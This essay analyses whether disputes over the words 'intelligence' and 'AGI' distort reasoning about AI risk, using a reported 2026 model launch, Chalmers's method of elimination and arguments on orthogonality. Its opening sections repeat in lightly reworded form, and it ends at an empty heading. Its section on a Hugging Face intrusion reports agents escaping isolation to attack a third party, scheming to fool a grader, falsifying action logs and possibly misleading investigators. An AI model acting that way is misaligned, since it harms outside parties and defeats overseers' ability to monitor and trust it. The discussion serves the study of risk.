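# Disputes over the Word "Intelligence" and Public Reasoning about AI Risk

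## The words in dispute and what a risk assessment needs

People who argue about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often end up arguing about words. They dispute whether a machine is "intelligent", whether it "understands", or whether "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) has arrived. AGI has no agreed definition, but it roughly means AI that matches humans across most cognitive work. These disputes matter for public decisions because governments, companies and voters often use these words when they judge what AI systems could do to people.

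On Thursday 3 September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a new model, GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "I think we're there" and left readers to decide whether the model qualified as AGI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, relaying the remark from the Washington Post). Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, quoted him as saying, more tentatively, that the arrival of AGI "might be about this model". On Sunday 6 September Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X, "AGI has arrived." His post had passed 10 million views by Monday morning, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

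Neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition of AGI or a test for it, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out. The Next Web did attribute a definition to Brockman, OpenAI's own "systems generally smarter than humans". But Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) gave OpenAI's definition as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, and a system could meet one of these definitions and fail the other. At the launch briefing, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). In March, the podcaster Lex Fridman had offered Huang an unusual definition, AI that could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion, and Huang answered that AGI was already here (Fortune, 2026). Roytburg's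 *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026) noted that Huang's September post did not mention the billion-dollar company.

Some people agreed with Huang's claim. Chase Lochmiller, whose company Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, had already called the town "the birthplace of AGI". The consultancy Forrester also accepted the label, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI, even though the models are astounding." At least one side had a financial interest, since Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. That is a reason to examine Huang's claim more closely, but, as The Next Web noted, it does not make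 the claim false.

The two camps had much in common. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems, ran Astra on ARC-AGI-3, in which a system explores unfamiliar environments and must work out the goal without written instructions. Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to a test) and 99.9% in one that preserves the model's reasoning between steps. ARC Prize published both numbers and still said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", according to *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* in The Next Web. The doubters denied that the scores were enough to justify the word, but they did not say that the scores were false.

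OpenAI's launch post also raised a factual problem. Emily Forlini, a Fortune reporter, compared archived copies of it and found five altered figures, according to The Next Web. The posted hallucination rate, which measures how often the model makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Rerunning the test can settle a disagreement about that number, but rerunning ARC-AGI-3 would not have brought Marcus and Huang closer to agreement.

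On the same Sunday, OpenAI published an essay in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting a system to act as its makers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. The Next Web contrasted the essay with Huang's post, presenting them as descriptions of one model "from opposite ends". I think they are closer than that.

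## The words in dispute and what a risk assessment needs

People who argue about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often end up arguing about words: whether a machine is "intelligent", whether it "understands", whether "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) has arrived. AGI has no agreed definition, but it roughly means AI that matches humans across most cognitive work. These arguments matter for public decisions because governments, companies and voters often use these words when judging what AI systems could do to people.

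On Thursday 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026), citing the Washington Post, reported that Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters "I think we're there" and left it to readers to decide whether the model qualified as AGI. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) quoted a more tentative remark from him: "I think it might be about this model." On Sunday 6 September, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X without qualification, "AGI has arrived." His post had passed 10 million views by Monday morning, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

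Neither Brockman nor Huang defined AGI or gave a test for it, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out. The Next Web did credit Brockman with OpenAI's own definition, systems generally smarter than humans. But Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) gave OpenAI's definition as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work. A system could meet one of these definitions and fail the other. At the launch briefing, Brockman himself called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept," according to a New Stack report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). In March, the podcaster Lex Fridman had offered Huang an unusual definition, under which AI would count as AGI if it could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang answered that AGI was already here,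 Fortune (2026) reported. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, noted that Huang's September post did not mention the billion-dollar company.

Some people agreed with Huang's claim. Chase Lochmiller, whose company Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, had already called the town "the birthplace of AGI". The consultancy Forrester also accepted the label in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI, even though the models are astounding." Huang had a financial interest in the claim, since Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. That is a reason to examine the claim more closely but, as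 The Next Web pointed out, it does not make the claim false.

The two camps agreed on much, including the test scores. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems, had run Astra on ARC-AGI-3, in which a system explores unfamiliar environments and must work out the goal without written instructions. Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to a test) and 99.9% in one that preserves the model's reasoning between steps. ARC Prize published both scores but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Its co-founder Mike Knoop accepted the scores but thought they fell short of what the word "AGI" requires.

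There were also factual problems. According to The Next Web, Fortune reporter Emily Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found five altered figures. The model's hallucination rate, which measures how often it makes things up, changed from 4.2% to 2% and then back to 4.2%. Rerunning the test can settle a disagreement about that number, but rerunning ARC-AGI-3 would not have brought Marcus and Huang any closer to agreement.

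On the same Sunday, OpenAI published an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting a system to act as its makers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. His warning depends on the state of alignment and monitoring, and would be equally strong whether or not Astra counted as AGI. He and Huang are therefore less opposed than The Next Web suggested when it presented them as describing one model from opposite ends.

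### Intelligence, understanding, AGI and superintelligence

Nobody has settled what "intelligence" means. In 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected some seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and their own field, and boiled them down to roughly this: how well an agent can achieve goals across a wide range of environments. Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others, and many credit a single underlying factor. Others reject the idea. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, holds that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*

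The mathematician Alan Turing met the same difficulty in 1950. His paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" opened with the question "Can machines think?", which he judged too unclear to be worth discussing and replaced with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine, and tries to tell which is which. Miłkowski (2022), in *Turing's Conceptual Engineering*, argues that Turing wanted to revise how people use the word "think", and that the test was a step towards a computational theory of thinking. Brockman retold the story in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, and admired how Turing had "sidestepped the question". His interviewer took it as obvious that machines could by now talk like people, and asked about AGI instead. Turing's game gave people something they could check, but once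 machines could do it, people argued about the term "AGI" instead.

"Understanding" causes a different problem. Some people mean that a system applies what it has learned correctly in new situations. Others mean that something lies behind the correct answers, such as a grasp of meaning or conscious experience, so they can accept that every answer a model gives is correct and still deny that it understands. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raises a more practical concern in Scientific American, that exams built for humans do not distinguish a machine that repeats its training data from one that learns flexibly.

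"AGI" became popular around the turn of the century among researchers who thought their colleagues had narrowed the field to single tasks such as chess. The term once covered physical skill, but when machines kept failing at handling objects, Mitchell says, common definitions shrank to cognitive tasks, and then to what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. "Superintelligence" means AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. People have lately blurred the two terms, Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told him that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, or are asking whether the machine is conscious. But breadth of ability is separate from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman in one narrow area, while the first large language models (systems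 trained to predict text) were general but barely articulate.

### The parts of a risk assessment

A risk assessment is a judgement of what harm could occur, by what route, how likely it is, how bad it would be, and how sure we are. Engineers have used a similar definition for decades. In 1981 Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick defined risk as a set of triplets, $R = \{\langle s_i, p_i, x_i \rangle\}$, where $s_i$ is a scenario, $p_i$ its probability and $x_i$ the damage if it happens. The scenario includes both the harm and the route. A spread around $p_i$ and $x_i$ represents how sure the assessor is.

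Take an AI system that helps people find flaws in software. Astra is such a system, so some of the entries have real figures.

The harm is the theft of records or the shutdown of a service through a flaw the owner does not know about. An attacker could use the AI system to produce a working exploit for a chosen target, then use it before the owner can patch the flaw. The harm could also occur without a human attacker. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a closed test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

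The likelihood of harm depends on what the system can do, who can use it and how quickly defenders act. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reported that Astra scored 100% on the security test ExploitBench, against 78.5% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, and 42.4% on another, ExploitGym, against 30.3%. OpenAI limited the strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers. Brockman told Stratechery that the company also put a quarter of its production engineers to work on securing its own systems and had Astra look for vulnerabilities.

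The severity of the damage would depend mostly on the target. Finding a flaw in a hospital's records system can take the same skill as finding one in a photo-sharing app.

A risk assessment also has to account for uncertainty. A score of 100% doesn't show how far the ability extends beyond what the test can measure. The gap between the two test results is a reason not to treat "good at finding flaws" as one quantity. Fried also reported OpenAI's acknowledgment that Astra was harder to monitor than the company would like in evaluations of whether the model could evade oversight, which weakens any confident claim about what the model would do unwatched.

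None of these entries contains the word "intelligence". Suppose a hospital's security staff put the chance of a serious break-in at 2% a year and the cost at $10 million, for an expected annual loss of $200,000. Evidence about the new models leads them to raise the chance to 5%, which raises the expected loss to $500,000. A patching programme that costs $150,000 a year and brings the chance back to 2% is now worth buying. The staff might revise their 2% estimate because of the ExploitGym result, but Huang's post gives them no reason to.

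OpenAI's safety rules include a capability threshold, a level of a specific ability that triggers extra safeguards. A model reaches the "critical" level in cybersecurity when it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI slowed Astra's release for more safety testing when it found that the model might reach that level, and it could do so without deciding whether the model was AGI.

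The example is an easy one because the system exists and people have tested it. The word "intelligence" tends to come back in two harder cases. In the first, an assessor has to guess how far skill on a test carries over to live networks that nobody has tried, and a notion of general ability is one way to make that guess. In the second, nobody has built the system yet, so there are no test results and forecasters have to reason from something broader. It is much less clear whether they can do so without the word or a close substitute.

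### Verbal disputes and conceptual engineering

A verbal dispute is a disagreement that exists only because the parties differ over what a word means. Part of the September quarrel fits this definition. Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, since people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who promoted AGI early on, denies that today's machines qualify, because a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet to learn. Each can accept the other's facts, and if nothing else divides them, they disagree only about what "general intelligence" means.

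People who argue over a word usually disagree about something else too, and the verbal dispute hides it. The philosopher David Chalmers gives a small example from his own field in his 2018 talk *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should it Be?* He admits that his argument over what counts as conceptual engineering is verbal, but adds that "there's an underlying nonverbal point" about which kind of work is important. Bach may have a similar point. A system that learned from very little data could pick up skills its makers never trained, and a risk assessor would want to know that. One way to find such points is Chalmers's method of elimination, in which people stop using the disputed word and check what they still disagree about.

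Halperin and the industry disagree about economic growth, and growth figures will show who was right, whatever anyone calls the technology. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have talked of growth of 5%, 10% or more. Halperin thinks each extra percentage point of growth should add about a point to real interest rates, and he told Roytburg that rates were nowhere near the level such growth implies. He expects something like the dot-com boom, but twice as fast and twice as hard.

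Conceptual engineering means assessing concepts or word meanings and changing them to serve a purpose better. Chalmers compares it with building bridges, in that people design a concept, use it, evaluate how well it works and repair it. How well a term works depends on its purpose. The researchers who took up "AGI" wanted to return their field to a neglected goal, and the term served them well. But a regulator wants to know which systems to inspect, and Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that no regulation could fit all the definitions of AGI at once.

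Chalmers also explains why the choice of words may matter to citizens even if theorists can be relaxed about it. In principle, anyone can make the same claim with an old word or a new one, and an ideal reasoner would not care which. But real people have strong associations with particular words. If that is right, a dispute over "intelligence" can do harm besides taking up time.

### How a dispute over a word could distort judgement

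The most direct danger is that people answer "is it really intelligent?" instead of "what can it do?" Someone who decides that Astra lacks a creative spark may worry less about its security skills, though the two have little to do with each other. An experiment could test for this. Researchers would give two groups the same full description of a system and its test results, tell one group that experts call it AGI and the other that they do not, and then ask both how likely a given harm is. A difference between the groups' answers would count as distortion only if the description was complete enough that the label added no real information. People can avoid this mistake, as Halperin did when he withheld the label but still thought the models astounding.

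Equivocation is harder to see, because each step can look fine. It means using one word in two senses within one argument, so that the conclusion does not follow. Suppose someone argues that AGI can do most economically valuable work, that Astra is AGI, and that Astra can therefore do most economically valuable work. The first premise uses OpenAI's definition of AGI. If the only support for the second is that Astra can tackle an open-ended range of tasks, the argument uses "AGI" in two senses. To show equivocation, a critic writes out the intended sense each time the word appears and looks for one sense that makes all the premises acceptable. If there is none, the argument fails; otherwise, the charge of equivocation fails and the critic has to attack a premise.

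A dispute can also take time and attention away from the evidence. Fried's report on Astra put Brockman's AGI remarks in the headline and opening lines, and the cybersecurity threshold and the fall in monitorability further down. That is suggestive at most, since the headline may have drawn in readers who then learned about both safety findings. A comparison would give better evidence. Anthropic, Meta and Google updated their leading models in the same week, and a researcher could measure how much of the coverage, or of a parliamentary hearing, went to safety findings when no one had claimed AGI.

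The same dispute can leave people better informed. After the argument over Astra's 99.9%, ARC Prize committed to publishing results from both harnesses side by side. The AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades, and found that nobody had directly evaluated the model on some of the abilities in question. Such work improves judgement only if it changes an entry in someone's risk assessment or shows where one is missing. A company deciding whether to use Astra on unfamiliar software can use the gap between 62.7% and 99.9%, because it shows how much the score depends on the harness.

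## The case for setting the word "intelligence" aside

The hospital's security staff could revise their estimate of a break-in without deciding whether any model was intelligent. Some people think AI risk in general can be assessed the same way. They hold that most disputes over "intelligence" are about the word, and that anyone judging the danger should set the word aside and talk about what the systems do. To defend this view, they need a way to tell when a dispute is about a word, and Chalmers offers one in *Verbal Disputes*.

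### Telling when a quarrel is about a word

Chalmers begins with a story from the philosopher William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the trunk is always between them. People disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, then behind it, then to its left. Everybody agrees about where the man and the squirrel were at every moment, so separating the two meanings settles the argument.

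Chalmers calls such a dispute broadly verbal because it arises wholly from a disagreement about what an expression means. He says "broadly" to include people who defer to others' usage. Suppose both parties use "go round" to mean whatever English speakers mean by it, but one is wrong about what that is. They then mean the same thing and one of them is right, but the argument is just as pointless. Many people would say they use "intelligent" however the experts use it, so the broad definition is the one that matters for AI.

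The word "wholly" matters too, because many disputes are only partly verbal. Whether a dispute is verbal also depends on who is having it, so nobody can show once and for all that a sentence like "Current models are not intelligent" is "just semantics". Two engineers who have read the same test results may disagree about it only because they use "intelligent" differently, but either of them may disagree about the facts with a politician who hasn't read the results.

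In Chalmers's method of elimination, the parties stop using the disputed term and look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about. The disagreement must be about more than words, and it must be part of the original dispute. If they find such a sentence, the original dispute was not wholly verbal, and they can argue about the new sentence instead. If they find none, the dispute was wholly verbal, with one exception. As a rough test of whether the new disagreement is part of the original dispute, they can ask whether settling it, either way, would lead reasonable people to agree about the original question.

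People arguing about a killing can still disagree about who used the knife if they stop using the word "murderer". But two people who disagree only about whether Pluto is a planet will struggle to find anything to disagree about without the word "planet". They could argue about how astronomers ought to use the word, but Chalmers doesn't count that disagreement, because resolving it settles the question about Pluto only by settling the question about the word.

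The exception is what Chalmers calls vocabulary exhaustion. If a language had only one moral word, "good", banning it would leave people unable to state a moral disagreement that might be real. Chalmers thinks this rarely happens in English, and only with very basic concepts. His candidates include "ought" and "conscious", since people could agree on everything else about a mouse and still have a real disagreement about whether it is conscious. But if two people agree on everything else about an object and still dispute whether it is a car, they disagree only about the word "car".

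Asking whether a system is "intelligent" seems more like asking whether a vehicle counts as a "car" than like asking whether something is conscious, because the answer depends mostly on how we use the word. Two people who agreed about what a system can do, how it learns, how it works inside and whether it is conscious would have very little left to disagree about. Consciousness has to be on that list because some people who deny that machines are intelligent mean that machines have no experience, and setting the word aside does not settle that disagreement.

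Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for decades, took much the same method from a party game in which players must describe a thing without using the obvious words. In *Taboo Your Words* (2008), he imagines Albert and Barry arguing over whether a tree that falls in a deserted forest makes a sound. Albert means acoustic vibrations and Barry means an auditory experience, so without the word "sound" they have nothing to argue about. The technique also exposes false agreement. Yudkowsky guessed that if a group of futurists were asked whether "Artificial Intelligence" would arrive within thirty years, at least half would say yes, but they would turn out to expect quite different things. Huang and Agüera y Arcas, who both say that AGI is here, may be a recent example of such false agreement.

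Yudkowsky's rule is stricter than Chalmers's in that he warns people against inventing a replacement for the banned word. He wants them to describe what they would observe and what mechanism would produce it.

### The method applied to one sentence

Suppose Anna says, "Current models are not really intelligent, so they pose no serious risk," and Ben disagrees. Her argument assumes, without saying so, that only something really intelligent could pose a serious risk. Ben asks her to restate the argument without "intelligent", "smart", "AGI" or any similar term. She now has to say what the models lack, and she could mean several things.

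| What Anna may mean | Does Ben have to deny it? | What it implies about the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Models have no conscious experience | No | Nothing about break-ins, unless experience would change what a model does |
| Models need far more data than a person to learn a skill | No | They may be slow to pick up new skills, but can still use the ones they have |
| Models cannot break into a defended system without step-by-step help | Yes | If true, attacks are less likely; a supervised trial would test it |
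| Models do nothing outside the task that people set them | Yes | If true, harm requires a human attacker or a careless instruction; records of their actions would test it |

Ben can grant the first two claims and still think the models dangerous. He has to contest the last two, which belong in a risk assessment, where they affect which scenarios to include and how likely each one is. Anna and Ben can now test whether a claim was part of their dispute. If Anna would change her mind about the risk on learning that a model had broken into a defended system unaided, then the third claim was part of it. She might still say that the model isn't *really* intelligent, but she and Ben would then agree about that danger and disagree only about the word.

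Chalmers has a special version of the method for questions of the form "What is X?", which he calls the subscript gambit. The parties replace the disputed word with two new terms, one for each definition. Let intelligence₁ be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, as Legg and Hutter have it, and let intelligence₂ be a conscious grasp of meaning. Anna's argument then comes in two versions. If she means intelligence₂, Ben may accept that current models lack it, but she owes him a reason to think that only things with intelligence₂ are dangerous, and a burglar's software does not obviously need a conscious grasp of anything. If she means intelligence₁, the missing premise is more plausible, but test results now count against her claim that the models lack it. Her original sentence was persuasive because it equivocated between the two. (Critics bring a similar charge against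 the argument that AI *is* dangerous.)

Anna may protest that she and Ben still disagree about which of the two is real intelligence. Chalmers expects this reply and grants that there may be a fact about which definition fits common usage. But once people agree on everything else about the two things, he can't see what else would depend on the answer. For example, it wouldn't help a company decide whether to patch its servers.

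The method should be repeated here, because "serious" is as ambiguous as "intelligent". If Anna means that no current model could kill thousands of people, and Ben means that one could empty a company's databases, they can both be right. They should say what damage they have in mind before they argue about how likely it is.

Ben isn't right just because Anna can't put the difference into other words. People often notice a real difference before they can describe it, so her failure shows at most that she has not yet given him a reason.

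### "Capabilities" in place of "intelligence"

Some researchers who work on catastrophic risk have recommended replacing "intelligence" with "capabilities" or "competence". They argue that "intelligence" makes people think of being human, alive or conscious, none of which a system needs in order to do damage. They also argue that sceptics can dismiss every new achievement as not true intelligence. Finally, they point out that people associate intelligence more with being good at mathematics than with being good at politics, though skill at manipulating people may be more dangerous.

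*Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"*, a chapter of an online book, retells an exchange between Yudkowsky and the technologist Jaron Lanier, who had argued on a panel that no machine could be intelligent because it was only a machine. Yudkowsky asked him whether that would still be true of a program that rewrote itself, built its own nanotechnology and flew to Alpha Centauri. Even if Lanier had said yes, people worried about such a program would have been no less worried.

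The chapter then builds a replacement. It starts from Legg and Hutter's definition and raises a difficulty: somebody who receives ten billion dollars can suddenly achieve far more goals, but has not become more intelligent. So the chapter divides by resources:

$$\text{intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{resources used}}$$

where optimization power is the ability to bring about one's goals across many environments. This gives "efficient cross-domain optimization". It may well be a better account of what people mean by the word, but it is a worse guide to risk. The victim of an attack cares about the numerator. A clumsy attacker with a thousand machines can do more harm than an elegant one with a laptop, and the division hides that.

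*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) names particular skills for some dangers and uses a broader word for others. For terrorism, it names hacking and virology, AI skills that would make cyberattacks and biological weapons easier for small groups, so an assessor knows what to test. For rivalry between states, it uses "superintelligence", defined as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and argues that a state with sole possession of it could speed up all its future military innovation. A list of skills would not express that worry, because the supposed danger is a lead in almost everything at once. Readers could still replace the word with its definition throughout and lose only brevity, although they might then have to ask what counts as a "cognitive" task.

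### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 provides some evidence on Anna's claims. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents (models that act on their own through software tools) to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each had to break into a target program through one specified flaw. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to leave one another messages, and some 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research, another independent group. Their three investigators spent six days at OpenAI.

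The evidence went against the third claim in the table, that models need step-by-step help to break into a defended system. The agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers and reached private records without anyone guiding them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know the attack was happening. Anna can raise two fair questions about this without using the banned word. One is how well defended the target was, since one agent had found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The other is whether these were "current models". OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the attack mainly to an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as the investigation, attributes roughly 5% of the activity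 to GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. Even that model was running without the filters that normally block hacking.

Her fourth claim, that models stay within their task, held up less well. METR found that agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and then continued anyway. One gave the reason "task impossible, peers doing it."

None of this settles whether the agents were intelligent. Within hours they had worked out how the test generated its answers. But METR reports that they expected an automatic grader to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they spent days on schemes to fool it. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had. Readers will disagree about whether that was brilliant or idiotic, but Hugging Face has the same security holes to fix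 either way.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. An assessor would also want to know whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and how training had produced the behaviour, but the agreement left out both questions. It also limited the inquiry to a period ending on 13 July, though OpenAI has said that the agents went on compromising its own systems after that date. Asking whether the agents were intelligent would not fill any of these gaps.

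The investigators still used some mental words. METR wrote that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", more than by stealing answers. A prediction can partly replace the word "motivated". An agent seeking answers should stop once it has them, while one trying to trick the grader should keep looking for information about grading. One of the main organising agents seemed to lose interest when others found no connection between Hugging Face's network and the test, which fits the second description, although METR notes that it may have run out of budget. Locking up the answers would do little to stop agents that want to know how the grader works, but removing the impossible tasks might stop them.

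"Knowingly" is harder to replace. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates incidents by deceptiveness and by "overreach", defined as how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended. One could instead say that the agent wrote down the limit before crossing it, but this works only if the written reasoning reflects what drives the agent, and the evidence on that has weaknesses. The investigators had too many transcripts to read, so they relied on AI models to sort them and did not carefully check the resulting tallies of motives. The sorting model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators.

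So the incident supports dropping "intelligence" from a risk assessment, but not dropping all talk of minds. "Motive" and "knowingly" stay because they change what an assessor expects the agents to do next.

### What people lose with the word

Chalmers accepts that words sometimes matter. A court has to decide what counts as murder, and the parties to a contract cannot set aside a word that determines when one of them must pay. For the same reason, some disputes over "AGI" in law and business cannot be resolved by dropping the word. Loaded words also matter, because whether the public calls an act "torture" affects how people respond to it, even when everyone knows exactly what happened. Sometimes the use of a word is itself the subject, as when a historian asks what people meant by it. The case for setting "intelligence" aside therefore applies only to judging what a system might do.

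Setting the word "intelligence" aside would lose something useful. Someone who hears that a person is highly intelligent expects that person to be good at many things, including some that nobody has tested. An AI system's abilities may also come together, whether or not anyone wants them all. A model that is good at working out what people believe can use that skill to explain things to them or to fool them. The plural "capabilities" can obscure this by suggesting that developers can choose each ability separately and leave out a dangerous one, such as deception.

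The Hugging Face agents give this objection some force. ExploitGym tested skill at exploiting software, but METR found that the agents also divided work among hundreds of participants, invented a system of signed messages after one agent accidentally impersonated another, and learned to make the record of their actions show commands they had not run. An assessor who had only exploit scores would have had no measure of any of this, but someone who thought of the agents as intelligent might at least have asked what else they could do.

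Defenders of the method can reply that it allows the generalisation but requires people to state it, for instance as "models that get better at exploiting software will also get better at coordinating with each other and at hiding what they do". Anna and Ben can disagree about that sentence, and researchers can check it by testing successive models on all three skills. It may be false, or true only of some skills, and Astra's uneven results on the two security tests are one reason for doubt. Chalmers allows that the old word may help here, because long use may have made ordinary language a good guide to which distinctions are important. But he says a claim found that way still needs its own evidence.

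That reply works well for systems that people can test, but less well for systems that nobody has built, where forecasters depend most on the generalisation and have the fewest results to check it against. They will probably replace "intelligent" with "generally capable", which has fewer associations with consciousness but is still the kind of single label that Yudkowsky told people not to invent. Forecasters would still have to say which abilities they expect to rise together, and why.

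## The case that the risk argument depends on what "intelligence" means

Forecasters who expect abilities to rise together also have to decide whether good conduct rises with them. The best-known argument that AI could wipe out humanity assumes that it need not. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) claim in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that this argument works only by using "intelligence" in two senses. If they are right, the dispute over the word matters to people judging the risk, because a conclusion that many of them fear would rest on an equivocation.

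### Two premises and two senses

Müller and Cannon reconstruct the argument from the writings of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others. One premise is the singularity claim, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. The mathematician I. J. Good gave a reason to expect this in 1965. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design a better machine, which could design a better one still.

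The other premise is the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's 2012 name for the claim that any level of intelligence can go with nearly any goal. Bostrom pictures intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, with possible agents at almost any point. A highly intelligent machine might have no goal except counting grains of sand or making paperclips. Together, the premises seem to show that a machine nobody can control might pursue something incompatible with human survival.

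Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. Superintelligence, as Bostrom describes it, covers virtually all domains, so the singularity claim is about general intelligence. When he states the orthogonality thesis, he means skill at instrumental reasoning, the ability to find effective means to whatever goals an agent has. With subscripts to mark the two senses, as in Chalmers's subscript gambit, the argument runs:

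- Premise 1: AI with superintelligence$_g$ is a realistic prospect and would escape human control.
- Premise 2: Any level of intelligence$_i$ can go with nearly any goal.
- Conclusion: Superintelligent$_{g,i}$ AI threatens human survival.

The argument is invalid because its first and second premises are about different machines, so both could be true and the conclusion false. General intelligence probably includes instrumental intelligence, but that doesn't make the argument valid. In the same way, skill at arithmetic can go with any religion, and bishops can do arithmetic, but it doesn't follow that a bishop can have any religion, because being a bishop involves more than arithmetic.

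Using one sense of "intelligence" throughout makes the argument valid, but Müller and Cannon think it is then unsound because it has a premise nobody should accept.

| Sense of "intelligence" | Singularity claim | Orthogonality thesis | Müller and Cannon's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, then instrumental | True | True | Invalid |
| General in both | True | Doubtful, since the machine could reflect on its goals | Unsound |
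| Instrumental in both | Doubtful, since the machine could not look beyond its task | True | Unsound |

If both premises are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis is hard to defend. A person raised to care only about paperclips could come to question that goal, and a machine that outperforms people at virtually everything should be able to do the same. A defender could say that the machine would be unable to reflect on its goals, would not bother to, would never revise them, or would revise them without changing its behavior. Müller and Cannon answer that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly, so the defender needs a new argument that a superintelligence would not.

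If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the weak point is the singularity claim. AlphaZero plays chess and Go far better than any person, but it threatens nobody because it processes nothing beyond the board. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that becomes dangerous by working out that it would win more games with more computing power, a secure electricity supply and nobody able to switch it off. To work this out, it has to reason about things outside the game. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Omohundro's computer reasons like the general. Müller and Cannon ask why a computer that can recognize that electricity matters to chess couldn't also recognize that some things matter more than chess.

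Müller and Cannon also consider two ways to defend the argument. First, a defender could hold that no goal is better than any other, so reflection would have nothing to discover. But then "risk" would mean only an outcome that is bad by the speaker's own ethics, and they object that nobody who gives the argument has stated or defended this assumption. Second, a machine might see that it ought to behave differently but have no motivation to do so. They think this is possible but needs its own defence, and it would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary.

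They do not conclude from this that AI is safe. They allow that highly capable instrumental AI could do very great damage if people design or use it badly, and end by admitting they may be wrong and that the stakes justify more work.

### Judging a new goal by the old one

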